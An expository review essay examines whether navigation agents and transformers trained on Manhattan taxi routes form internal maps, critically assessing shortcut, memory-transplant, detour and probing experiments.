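Sorscher, Mel and colleagues at Stanford had earlier found, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, that networks trained to path integrate develop hexagonal grids if their units' activity can't fall below zero, and used a mathematical theory of pattern formation to explain why. In their reply to the criticism, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, they disputed the claim that grids are more fragile than earlier work had reported, and argued that the critics' simulations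 should be judged against this theory. The critics, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, repeated in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that grid-like tuning almost never appears unless researchers insert it separately.

On both views, grids depend on more than the task of tracking position. Banino's results fit this, since the networks formed no grids without dropout or a similar method. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the extra conditions are natural, and so whether the networks help explain why brains have grid cells.

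The cause of the grid-like pattern doesn't affect what the shortcut tests showed, because the policy network received the same code regardless. It would presumably have taken the same shortcuts if a programmer had written that code by hand. Even if grids always emerged from path integration, the shortcuts still wouldn't show that the agent had stored the walls.

The dispute does matter for the claim that the agent developed a spatial metric by itself. The first network was trained to output position, so its code for position wasn't emergent in Li and colleagues' sense. However, its designers didn't specify the form of the code in the layer before.

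An agent trained without position targets can represent space quite differently. Muryy, Siddharth and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space*, examined an agent that another team had trained to reach the place shown in a target image, using only its current view. They could decode the agent's location from its internal activity, but that activity was organised mainly by the agent's goal and the direction it faced, and much less by its location. Their decoder was a small non-linear network, so its success is weaker evidence of a simple internal map than a linear probe's would be.

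### Agents that had seen the shortcut before

Some people keep to a route they know even when a shorter one is available. Psychologists measure this with the dual-solution test. Participants walk round a virtual maze several times along a fixed route, noting the objects they pass. The experimenters then ask them to find particular objects, and record how often they cut through the maze instead of following the route. Researchers usually take a high rate of shortcuts as a sign of map-like knowledge, but people who have that knowledge can still choose the familiar route.

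Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a small imitation of this test to see whether an agent's "home" environment affects how often it takes shortcuts. They had read that in the human version, people from Padua, which has winding streets, took more shortcuts than people from Salt Lake City, which has a grid.

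The agent moved around a square room with an invisible goal at the end of a corridor. It could always enter the corridor by a long route. Sometimes a pink section of the corridor wall was missing, which opened a shortcut. The agent saw only the distance and colour of the wall along 12 lines of sight. Each layer of its network had just 64 units.

The shortcut was open in a fixed proportion of each agent's training episodes, from 10% for some agents to 80% for others. At 36 points during training, Liu and Borisyuk froze a copy of each agent's network and tested it from 50 starting positions, with the shortcut open and then closed. All the agents quickly learned the long route. By the end, agents trained with the shortcut open in 10% of episodes used it about half the time, while those trained with it open in at least 30% nearly always used it.

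The last result is weaker evidence of a map than it appears, because every agent had already encountered the open shortcut in training. People in the usual dual-solution test have only walked round the outside. The pink wall also disappeared whenever the shortcut was open, so an agent could succeed just by going the long way when the wall was there and through the gap when it wasn't. An agent that had never encountered an open shortcut would have been a better test, but Liu and Borisyuk don't report one.

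The low rate among the 10% agents is equally ambiguous. Taking the long way slowed them in only one training episode in ten, so they had little incentive to change, and Liu and Borisyuk think the agents might have caught up with more practice. The researchers suggest a similar experiment on people, in which a few guided trips through the middle of the maze should greatly increase the use of shortcuts. If it worked, it would be hard to tell whether the trips had taught people the layout or just that they were allowed to leave the route.

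### What changed inside the small agents

Liu and Borisyuk mapped where each unit in the network's memory layer was active. These maps became consistent early in training, at about the time the agents mastered the long route. They then hardly changed while shortcut use continued to rise, so a stable representation of location wasn't enough to make an agent take the shortcut.

The units' response to the pink wall developed differently. At first it weakened in most agents, though less in those that saw the wall most often. Later, it became strongest in the agents that used the shortcut most, even though they had seen the wall less often. Learning to act on the wall seems to have strengthened the response more than repeated exposure did.

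They also found that the layer's overall activity differed according to which way the agent would enter the corridor, even when it passed through similar positions. They interpret this as a code for the planned route. But an agent heading for the gap sees different things from one taking the long way. To control for this, they replayed one partly trained agent's actions through all the other networks, so that every network received the same views. The difference in activity still grew over training.

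This control shows that the networks themselves had changed. But it also makes "planned route" a less natural description of the activity, because none of the agents was choosing where to go during the replay. The activity could reflect the direction of travel or the recent turns, both of which differ between the two routes. Researchers could test this by editing the activity to resemble that of an agent heading for the gap and seeing whether the agent changes course. Liu and Borisyuk leave such experiments to later work.

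An earlier study by the same pair, *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2023), used even smaller agents, with 16 units per layer, in a simulated water maze. In the original maze, an animal swims through cloudy water to find a hidden platform. The pair sorted the agents' paths into five types: getting stuck, circling, checking corners, reaching the platform indirectly, and reaching it directly. As training went on, the agents generally circled less and used the room's landmarks more, as rats and people do.

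Agents with more direction-sensitive units swam directly to the platform more often. So did agents with more location-sensitive units, though the relationship was weaker. These are correlations, and the label "direct" is unreliable because the platform was near a corner. An agent that checked the nearest corner and happened to be right would probably have been wrongly counted as going directly to the platform.

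### Places that were never goals

Banino's agent could travel to a place it had merely passed, but only after the researchers copied the code for that place into its goal memory. Normally, it stored a code only when it reached the goal. The rats in Tolman and Honzik's latent-learning experiment did more, since they remembered what they had learned before there was any food to find.

Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Learning*, tested whether trained networks can use past experience in this way. In their navigation tasks, agents learned to reach some objects and saw others that were never their goals. When those other objects later became the goals, the agents did poorly, even though they had seen where the objects were. The researchers see the same weakness in language models that learn a fact in one direction, such as who someone's parent is, but can't answer the reverse question.

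Giving the system relevant past episodes along with the new task improved its results on many of these problems, because it could work out the answer from those episodes instead of relying on what training had stored in its weights. Systems used retrieved episodes better if their training examples had required them to use information from earlier in the same example. However, the episodes were retrieved by an "oracle", a procedure that already knew which ones were relevant, while an agent on its own would also have to find them.

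Retrieval makes both success and failure on a novel-route test harder to interpret. An agent that fails to reach an object it has seen may have no usable record of it, or may have a record that its current task doesn't prompt it to retrieve. An agent that succeeds after retrieving the old episode can evidently work out a route from that record, but it may have had no map until then.

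## Navigation agents trained without sight

An agent with a camera may pass a novel-route test by recognising something along the way. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues ruled this out in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) by training agents that could not see, hear or touch anything. At each step, an agent received the goal's coordinates, such as 5 m north and 2 m west of the start, and its own position and heading in the same coordinate frame.

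The test did not rule out path integration. The simulator performed this integration for the agent without error, so the agent always had the straight-line direction to its goal, but no direct information about the walls in between.

The researchers trained the agent in virtual copies of 483 real buildings and tested it in 18 others. It could move forward 25 cm, turn 10° left or right, or stop, and it had to stop within 20 cm of the goal. It learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for reaching the goal and for reducing its distance from the goal, measured along the shortest walkable route. The agent stored its memory as a list of 3,072 numbers, which it reset at the start of each trip and updated at every step. Unlike Banino's agent, which received ready-made codes for its own position and the goal's, the blind agents had nothing in their design that favoured a map.

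### Finding the way by touch alone

To score the agents, the researchers used a measure from Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, called success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of trips. For each trip *i*, Sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the distance the agent travelled. Suppose an agent makes four trips, each with a shortest route of 10 m. It completes the first three in 10 m, 12.5 m and 20 m and fails the last. Its path efficiency is (1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or 57.5%.

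The measure penalizes failures and long routes in a single score, so an agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary gets the same 50% as one that takes perfect routes and fails half the time. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) also points out that the measure doesn't penalize turning on the spot, and that scores aren't comparable between sets of trips with very different lengths, because a long trip leaves more room for deviations.

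The blind agents reached the goal on 95.1% of trips in the new buildings, with an efficiency of 62.9%. For comparison, Wijmans and colleagues programmed a wall-follower that heads straight for the goal until it hits a wall, then follows the wall round the obstacle. They specified whether it should turn left or right each time. It always reached the goal, but its efficiency was only 46%.

This rules out only one heuristic. The trained agents also spent most of their time near walls, and they could have learned where doorways tend to be from training in hundreds of buildings. A rule based on that knowledge might well beat the wall-follower, even if the agent kept no record of the building it was in.

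The agents learned to detect when they hit walls. An agent that tries to move forward but stays in the same place has probably hit something. A linear probe on an agent's memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. A probe using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers reached 96%.

The agents also used information from much earlier in the trip. When the researchers limited the memory to the latest step, the agents almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 m on average. These agents weren't trained with a shortened memory, which may exaggerate the effect. Agents trained with a limited memory did better, but even those with 256 steps, the longest limit the researchers had the resources to train, didn't match agents with unlimited memory.

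### Giving one agent's memory to another

To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues adapted an experiment that Emil Menzel published in 1973. Menzel had a person carry a chimpanzee around and show it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's steps.

In the artificial version, one blind agent travelled from a starting point to a goal. The researchers copied its final memory into a second blind agent and gave that agent the same trip. They had trained the second agent separately to make trips with a memory inherited this way. They had not rewarded the first agent for storing anything that would help a successor. Neither agent had trained in the test buildings.

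The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, about the same as the best agents with cameras. This is 22 points higher than the first agent's 62.9%, but the inherited memory doesn't account for all the difference. The second agent had its own training for the task, and the researchers tested it only on trips that the first had completed. The first agent's efficiency would be about 66% if its failed trips were also excluded.

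The fairer comparison is with two control groups of second agents. One group started with an empty memory. The other received the memory of an untrained network with random weights that the researchers had moved along the first agent's path, and it did no better than the first group. The trained agent's memory improved efficiency by about 13 points and success by 4 points over both controls. The controls therefore scored about 72%, well above the first agent, without any useful memory of the building.

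The untrained network is a good control because even random weights can preserve traces of a network's inputs, which a second agent might learn to use. Since the untrained network's memory didn't help the second agent, the useful memory must have come from learning to navigate, not just from having a recurrent network.

In another test, the second agent started at the goal and had to return to the start. It did as well as on the original trip, which is evidence against a chain of responses, since a list of turns would be hard to use backwards. But the agent could still have followed a remembered trail, because the first agent received its exact position at every step, and a list of positions along a clear path works in both directions.

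The researchers also trained the second agent to manage without its position sensor, then tested it with the sensor switched off. With only the inherited memory and a record of its last action, the agent could often complete trips of up to 5 m. Return trips were easier, partly because it could make progress just by turning round and walking forward.

The transplant shows that the first agent's memory contains information another network can learn to use, but not how the first agent used it. This makes it closer to a probe than to an intervention. A more direct test would edit the first agent's memory during a trip, such as by moving a remembered wall, to see whether the agent changed course to avoid it. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete account of how the agent builds its map or what else it stores.

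### Floor plans from memory

The researchers next trained a separate network to draw a plan of the walkable floor from an agent's final memory. They limited the plan to areas within 2.5 m of places the agent had visited, and tested the network in buildings that neither it nor the agent had trained on. They scored each plan by its overlap, the area shared by the drawn and true floors divided by the total area they cover together.

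The average overlap was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. If the true and drawn floors each covered 100 m², they would share about 49 m² at 32.5% overlap and about 22 m² at 12.5%. The trained agents' plans were therefore rough, but much better than those from untrained agents.

Some of the detail came from what the decoder had learned about typical building layouts. For example, when an agent had travelled beside one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, even though the agent might never have touched that second wall. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the decoder needed both the agent's memory and this learned information.

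The untrained memories went through the same kind of decoder, so the decoder's expectations about buildings can't explain the 20-point difference. A remembered path and a few collisions might explain it, since a decoder could draw open floor along the path and walls where the agent hit something. To check, researchers could train a decoder on the recorded path and collisions alone. If it drew equally good plans, the overlap would be no evidence that the agent had worked out the layout.

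### Skipping loops and crossing new ground

An agent exploring by touch often goes into a dead end and comes out again. Wijmans and colleagues marked these loops by hand in 216 trips, and 62% of the trips had at least one. The average loop took 101 steps and covered about 8 m.

They then trained decoders to recover an agent's earlier positions from its memory. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m when the decoder received the memory from a different trip. Errors were larger for positions on a loop in the agent's path. The memory seems to keep the parts of a trip that led to the goal and lose much of the rest.

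This offers a simpler explanation for some of the second agent's shortcuts. Suppose the first agent walks 10 m down a corridor, spends 8 m going into a dead-end room and out again, then walks another 10 m to the goal. A second agent that inherits the path without the detour walks 20 m instead of 28 m. Its efficiency is 100% and the first agent's is 71%, but the second agent has not crossed new ground or compared routes.

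An agent needs more than a list of turns to cut out a loop, because it has to detect that its path has returned to the same place. But this is easy for an agent that always receives its exact coordinates.

The researchers tested whether the second agents also found new routes by looking at trips on which the first agent had been less efficient than average. The second agent was on average 0.32 m from the nearest point of the first agent's path, and 0.55 m on return trips. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the memory includes inferences about unvisited space, which let the second agent cut across a room instead of following two of its sides.

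A distance of 0.32 m is only slightly more than one forward step. The average could hide a few large shortcuts, but those may not be due to the inherited memory, since an agent with an empty memory would also leave the old path whenever it headed straight for the goal. The researchers report the distance only for agents with a useful inherited memory. The evidence that second agents skip loops is much stronger, because the researchers compared them with controls and found that agents with the trained memory skipped far more.

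Wijmans told his university, Georgia Tech (2023), that the result showed the hypothesis was "true, or at the very least along the right direction." The more cautious claim seems right. The agents learned to store information about an unfamiliar building that was useful for travelling through it in either direction, but it is less clear whether they could use that information to work out a substantially new route.

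### Training in one building or many

The variety of buildings in training made a large difference. Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents of the same design in one building each, using three buildings in all. Instead of following walls, these agents always reached the goal by almost the shortest route in the building they were trained in, with an average efficiency of 99%, but they never reached it in other buildings.

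The main agents could not succeed by memorising routes, because their coordinates started from a new origin and direction on every trip and, without sight, they couldn't tell which of the 483 buildings they were in. They had to learn how to find out about a building as they moved through it. The single-building agents had coordinates fixed to their building, so the same coordinates always referred to the same place, and the agents could learn which way to go from each place.

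This comparison changed both the number of buildings and the coordinate system, so it can't show how much each contributed. An agent trained in one building with new coordinates on every trip would help separate the two effects.

The 0% score shows that the single-building agents hadn't learned to map new buildings. It doesn't show that they had no map of the training building, since even a perfect map of one building is useless in another. They may have stored only the best action at each place, like a model-free agent, or how the rooms connect. Closing a door on a usual route in the training building would help distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers don't report such a test.

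The agents that couldn't cope with a new building had the highest efficiency score, so efficiency alone would have been misleading. Anderson and colleagues recommended that researchers always report how much experience an agent has had of its test environment. In the work they reviewed, this ranged from none to days or weeks of training in the same place.

### Do agents that can see make maps too?

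Wijmans and colleagues also tried to decode floor plans from an agent with a depth camera and got mixed results. The decoded plans overlapped the real ones slightly less for the trained agent than for an untrained one (40.1% against 42.9%). The trained agent did better (61.8% against 53.1%) on a second measure, which gives equal weight to accuracy on floor and on obstacles. A decoder that marked nearly everything as floor could get a fair overlap while scoring close to 50% on the second measure. The untrained agent's higher overlap may therefore mean little, but the trained agent's 61.8% isn't convincing evidence of a map either.

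The researchers couldn't use the transplant test on sighted agents, because these already travel so efficiently that an inherited memory would help little. They suggest that an agent learns to make a map only when training offers no easier solution. A sighted agent might also remember just a sparse graph of places and use its camera for the details.

Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a training method in *Learning with a MOLE*. They argue that an agent with a camera can avoid an obstacle either by looking at it or by remembering it, and that training favours looking because it requires no memory. A sighted agent explores a building and passes its memory to blind helpers, which have to reach points 3 to 5 m away. Training on the helpers' mistakes updates the sighted agent's network as well as their own, so the sighted agent learns to store what the helpers need to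 find their way.

Bono's team decoded floor plans from the sighted agents' memories and checked whether each plan contained a route to points reachable in the real building. The table compares three training methods in noise-free simulation. "Imitation" means training an agent to copy the shortest routes.

| Initial training | Trips completed | Floor-plan overlap | Reachable points with a route on the plan |
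|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 89.6% | 31.0% | 37.9% |
| Imitation, on long and short trips | 94.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Imitation, with blind helpers | 95.5% | 19.8% | 66.5% |

The plans with the greatest overlap weren't the best for finding routes. A plan can show nearly all of the floor correctly and still be useless if it shows a doorway as closed. The overlap figures for the blind agents could therefore understate or overstate how useful their memories were.

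The two imitation methods produced almost equally successful agents but very different plans, so high success in unfamiliar buildings is weak evidence that an agent has a decodable map. Bono and colleagues found some practical benefit from the helpers on a real robot. It completed nine of 11 trips after training with the helpers, eight after ordinary imitation and five after reinforcement alone, so the two imitation methods differed by only one trip.

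In later work with a sighted agent on a real robot, *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) decoded a floor plan of the 3 m square around the robot from the agent's memory. The plans matched the building well, even around doors and glass walls. But the robot may have seen much of this small area moments earlier, so the result isn't evidence of a map of the whole building.

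The robot depended on its memory less than the blind agents did. When the researchers erased the memory every three seconds, or about every nine decisions, success fell from 100% to 75%. The true drop may be smaller, since the same agent averaged 92.5% over 80 other trips. Without its memory, the robot lost track of where it had explored and got stuck.

Janny and colleagues found signs of short-range planning but no evidence of correct long-term plans. The robot sometimes committed to a long route that a person would quickly have recognised as hopeless. It failed every time on one trip where the shortest walkable route was much longer than the straight-line distance. An agent with a good local map and a vector to its goal would probably fail in this way, because neither shows when it needs to start by moving away from the goal.

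## A transformer trained on Manhattan taxi rides meets detours

Wijmans's blind agents received their exact position at every step. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues gave their models only the names of a starting corner and a destination, and the turns so far. The models were transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of symbols and assigns a probability to each symbol that could come next.

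Here the symbols were the names of street corners, eight compass directions and an end marker. A ride might read "corner 820, corner 3011, south, south-west, south, end". The model never received distances or the names of the corners in between, so it had to infer the taxi's position from the directions.

### Three ways of crossing Manhattan

The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where a street is a link from one intersection to the next. A taxi can typically leave an intersection in two directions. Vafa and colleagues started from 2014 taxi records, which give each ride's pick-up and drop-off points but not its route, so they generated routes in three ways and trained a separate model on each set.

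| Training set | Routes | Rides | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Shortest route between a real pick-up and drop-off | 2.9 million | 89 million weights |
| Noisy shortest paths | The same, after adding random "traffic" to every street, with 50 different traffic patterns | 31 million | 1.5 billion weights |
| Random walks | Random start, then 3 to 100 random legal moves | 91 million | 1.5 billion weights |

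No pair of start and destination appeared in both the training and test rides. The models still produced a legal route to the destination for 96% to 99% of the test pairs, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. However, a test route could have appeared in training as part of a longer route, because any stretch of a shortest path is itself a shortest path.

### Why a legal next turn proves little

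The usual test of such a model is whether the turn it gives the highest probability is legal, and all three models passed almost every time. To explain why this is weak evidence of a map, Vafa and colleagues describe the street network as a finite automaton, a fixed set of states with rules for how each symbol leads from one state to another. Each state pairs the taxi's current corner with its destination. The destination matters because the end marker is legal only there. With 4,580 corners, there are 4,580², or about 21 million, states.

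A model that always accepted every legal next symbol and no others would have recovered the whole automaton, but a model can be right nearly every time without recovering any of it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column still has room.

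Suppose the board has 1,000 rows, and a program picks a column at random without looking at the game. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so if all combinations of heights are equally likely, all seven columns have room in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of positions. The program can't make an illegal move in any of those positions, even though it stores nothing about the board.

The Manhattan test has a similar weakness. Eight directions allow only 255 different sets of exits, so on average at least 18 corners must share each set that occurs. A model that tracked which set applied, but not which corner the taxi was at, would always choose a legal turn.

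Vafa and colleagues' alternative comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about automata. If an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two different states, some sequence of symbols is legal from one but not the other. That sequence may be long, so a test has to look more than one turn ahead.

### Compression and distinction on a small grid

A taxi starts at the south-west corner of a grid of two-way streets, with four corners from west to east and three from south to north. It reaches corner P whether it goes north and then east or east and then north. When both rides have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other.

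Sequence compression measures whether the model treats two routes to the same state alike. Vafa and colleagues pick a state at random and two routes of equal length that lead to it. They sample 30 complete continuations from the model after one route, using only symbols to which it gives a probability above 1%. They then check whether every symbol in those continuations also has a probability above 1% after the other route. The pair of routes fails if any symbol is at or below that threshold.

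Suppose the model assigns a 2% probability to going north after "north, east" and 0.5% after "east, north". Going north from P is legal, and both probabilities are low. But only the 2% figure is above the cut-off, so the pair fails if any of the 30 continuations starts with north.

Sequence distinction measures whether the model distinguishes rides that end in different states. On the same grid, "east, east, north" leads to a corner Q, one block east of P. The taxi can go north, south, east or west from either corner, but two moves east are legal only from P, because from Q they would take the taxi off the grid.

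Five continuations of up to three moves, not counting those that use the end marker, are legal from P and become illegal from Q only at the last move. They are "east, east" and the four that add one move north or south before the final move east. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the route to P and rejects after the route to Q. A model that gets only "east, east" right has a recall of 0.20. Distinction precision takes the continuations that the model accepts after one route and rejects after the other, and measures the share that are legal from only the first route's corner.

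### What the models scored

The location probe in this table is a linear probe for the taxi's current corner, applied to the model's last layer.

| Training set | Next turn legal | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
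| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two models trained on efficient routes do badly on everything except the older measures. The random-walk model is harder to judge. It almost always distinguishes different states, but two states picked at random are usually far apart, so this is weak evidence that it can distinguish neighbouring corners such as P and Q. It also half the time treats two routes to the same state as if they led to different states.

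A compression score of 0.50 may reflect only rare errors, because one mismatch anywhere in the continuations fails the pair. If the 30 continuations averaged 50 symbols each, a mismatch in about one symbol in 2,200 would fail half the pairs. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next symbol, the random-walk model scored 100%.

The result also depends on the 1% cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.01%, the random-walk model's compression rose to 0.79, while its distinction precision and recall stayed at 1.00 and 0.97. At 0.0001%, compression reached 0.99, but recall fell to 0.11 because the model accepted almost anything. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model is incoherent at every cut-off. This is fair for the shortest-path model, whose distinction scores never rose above 0.38, but the random-walk model did much better at 0.01% than in the main results.

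A perfect predictor of the random-walk rides would pass this test, because the chances of each next turn depend only on the taxi's corner, its destination and the number of moves so far, and the two routes share all three. The random-walk model's mismatches are therefore real errors. But a perfect predictor of the noisy shortest paths could fail. A ride that avoids one avenue is evidence of heavy traffic there, so different routes to the same corner can justify different predictions about the next turns. The score of 0.05 could partly reflect good guesses about traffic.

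### Forcing the taxi off its route

The detour test starts with a pair of corners from the test set, one as the start and one as the destination. The model takes its most likely turn at each step, but with a fixed probability the researchers replace that turn. The replacement is any legal turn in a random detour, and the legal turn to which the model assigns the lowest probability in an adversarial detour. The researchers always leave the taxi a legal way to reach its destination within 100 moves. The model then continues from the sequence with the replacement in it, and the ride counts as valid only if every turn is legal and it ends at the destination.

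A detour in this test replaces one of the taxi's turns without closing the street, so the taxi can go straight back to the street it was forced off. Tolman and Honzik's rats, by contrast, met a block and had to work out which other paths it affected. The model has to identify the corner it has reached and find a route from there. Its input includes the replacement turn but no distances, so it can't rely on path integration and needs some record of where each turn leads.

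| Share of valid rides | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random detours | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths, adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths, random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths, adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks, random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
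| Random walks, adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

Many of these figures have standard errors of about 0.05, so the small differences mean little. The fall to 0.69, however, suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail to complete a ride. Rides in the shortest-path data average about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of being replaced, 68% of 38-turn rides (0.99³⁸) will have no replacements, which is almost exactly the share the model completed. The estimate is rough because rides vary in length and a random replacement can match the turn the model had chosen.

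*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) supports this reading. Its new model was trained on the same shortest-path rides and tested with detours that always differed from the model's first choice. With 1% detours, 69.2% of 1,000 rides were valid. The model's compression and distinction scores were also close to the original model's. Training it to predict eight turns ahead, with an extra objective for its internal activity, raised the valid share only to 73.3%.

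The kind of route used in training seems to matter more for robustness than model size or the amount of training data. The noisy-path model was the same size as the random-walk model and trained on more symbols in total, since it went through its 1.7 billion symbols five times while the random-walk model went through its 4.7 billion once. It still failed as quickly as the small model. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in transformers trained on the board game Othello, where synthetic games produced a far more robust model than championship games.

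This has two possible explanations. Random walks enter each intersection from many directions and leave by every exit, so they may force a model to learn the whole network. They may also help because they resemble rides with detours. A shortest-path model's training data contains no rides that go the wrong way, so one forced turn puts its input out of distribution, and it may fail for that reason regardless of what it has learned about the streets. The random-walk model's success at 50% random detours is good evidence that it can track its position through irregular routes, but its training data was full of such routes.

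Some of its remaining errors seem to come from stopping training too early. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that performance on the random walks was still improving after one pass through the data, so they trained for six. Their ordinary next-turn model reached a compression of 0.65, and 85% of its rides were valid with 75% random detours. A model that also learned to predict its own next internal state reached 0.71 and 95%.

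Vafa and colleagues take the match between their scores and the detour results as a sign that the scores measure the right thing. The match is weaker among the four models that Teoh and colleagues compared. One with a compression score of 0.32 completed 87% of its rides, slightly more than the ordinary model, which scored 0.65. Another scored 0.64 and completed 95%. Compression may separate very poor models from good ones, but it doesn't reliably predict which good models will handle detours better.

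### Drawing the map that the routes imply

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each model's routes. They picked 6,400 random pairs of corners and had each model generate a ride for every pair. Because these pairs differ from those in training, the models made more mistakes than before. About 20% of the random-walk model's rides were invalid.

The drawing algorithm starts with every intersection in its true place and no streets. It follows each ride turn by turn and adds the real street whenever there is one. If the model goes north-west where no street does, the algorithm invents a street labeled north-west. It ends that street at the point within half a mile from which the rest of the ride makes sense for longest. Each intersection can have only one exit in each direction and, in the main version, only four exits in total. The algorithm abandons any ride it can't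 fit within these limits, including 1,987 of the random-walk model's 6,400 rides.

The resulting map looks little like Manhattan. Some streets labelled north-west run east, and others would have to pass over the streets between their ends. Allowing more exits or longer streets didn't help.

The researchers tested whether a model with a good map could have produced the false streets by making a few wrong turns. They generated correct rides from the real map and randomly relabelled a turn in 20% of them, so that the share of invalid rides matched the random-walk model's. From these rides, the algorithm drew a map much closer to the real one. They concluded that the transformer wasn't simply making occasional transcription errors.

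The control rules out one kind of mistake, in which a driver who knows where the taxi is names a single turn wrongly. The rest of the ride still follows the real route, so the algorithm can often account for the relabelled turn by adding one short false street. If a driver with a perfect map mistook one corner for another, the next several turns would suit the wrong corner, and the algorithm might need to add a long false street, or several, to fit them. The control matched the number of invalid rides but didn't include this second kind of mistake.

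Vafa and colleagues also drew maps from 50,000 rides between pairs of corners like those in training. More than 95% of these rides were valid, but the maps still had false streets, so unfamiliar pairs aren't the only cause. However, even a 4% error rate would mean 2,000 invalid rides, more than in the original drawing, and the algorithm never removes a street once it has added one.

### From incoherent routes to an incoherent map

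The argument that the transformers lack a coherent map can be set out in five steps:

1. A model that had recovered the street map would accept, after any route, exactly those continuations that are legal from the corner it had reached.
2. The transformers don't do this. They accept different continuations after different routes to the same state, and some of their routes use streets that don't exist.
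3. Random transcription errors, in the same share of rides, produce a much less distorted map.
4. The transformers' output therefore doesn't come from a coherent map with a few random errors added.
5. The map inside the transformers is therefore incoherent, and this is why detours defeat them.

The first premise, Vafa and colleagues' definition of recovery, is strict. Training only on shortest paths doesn't teach a model to accept a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so the model could fail the definition while predicting its training data perfectly. The evidence for the second premise is strong for the shortest-path model but weaker for the random-walk model, because the latter's compression score depends heavily on the cut-off. The third premise is correct for the errors the researchers simulated.

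The inference from incoherent output to an incoherent internal map is the step most open to challenge. Vafa and colleagues define recovery by the sequences a model accepts, and their tests don't examine the model's internals. If "world model" means only the map those sequences imply, the conclusion hardly goes beyond the evidence. But if it means an internal representation, the argument also needs the premise that a model with an accurate map would use it reliably.

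To produce a legal route, a model has to represent the streets, keep track of the taxi's position and choose a turn that is possible from there. A fault in any of these can lead to an illegal turn, and the detour test, the compression score and the drawn map can't show which one failed. The location probe's 99% accuracy on the random-walk model shows that the model usually contained information about the taxi's position. It doesn't show whether the model used that information, or whether the information was there when a ride went wrong. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examine the random-walk model's internal activity and argue that its map is accurate and the errors arise elsewhere.

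## What the taxi transformer represents inside

In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues released an analysis of the random-walk model. They conclude that it has a faithful map of Manhattan but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position. For every symbol in the ride so far, the model holds a list of 1,600 numbers, and each of its 48 layers reads and adds to those numbers. If the model tracks the taxi, the current position should be encoded in the list for the latest turn.

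### Finding the intersections and streets

Beckmann's team averaged these lists over many visits to the same intersection, then subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave each intersection a direction in a 1,600-dimensional space. To decode the taxi's position on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was nearest to the current activity. At layer 18, this identified the correct intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections in the test rides, and 78% of the time for the worst one.

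The directions also reflect the geography of the city. A linear formula fitted to 80% of the intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of the rest with an R² of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. The same procedure gave about 0.5 for an untrained network.

A street map also has to include where each turn leads, and Beckmann's team tested this in two ways. In one, the steering test, they gave the model an artificial prompt that belonged to no particular ride, added the direction for one intersection, and followed it with a legal turn. They then measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first among 4,516 candidates for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested, and in the top five for 93.3%.

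The probing test used a separate linear probe for each of the eight compass directions. Each probe was trained to predict, from the transformer's internal activity during ordinary rides, where a turn in its direction would lead, whether or not the taxi took it. At intersections left out of the probes' training, the predictions were right 89.2% of the time.

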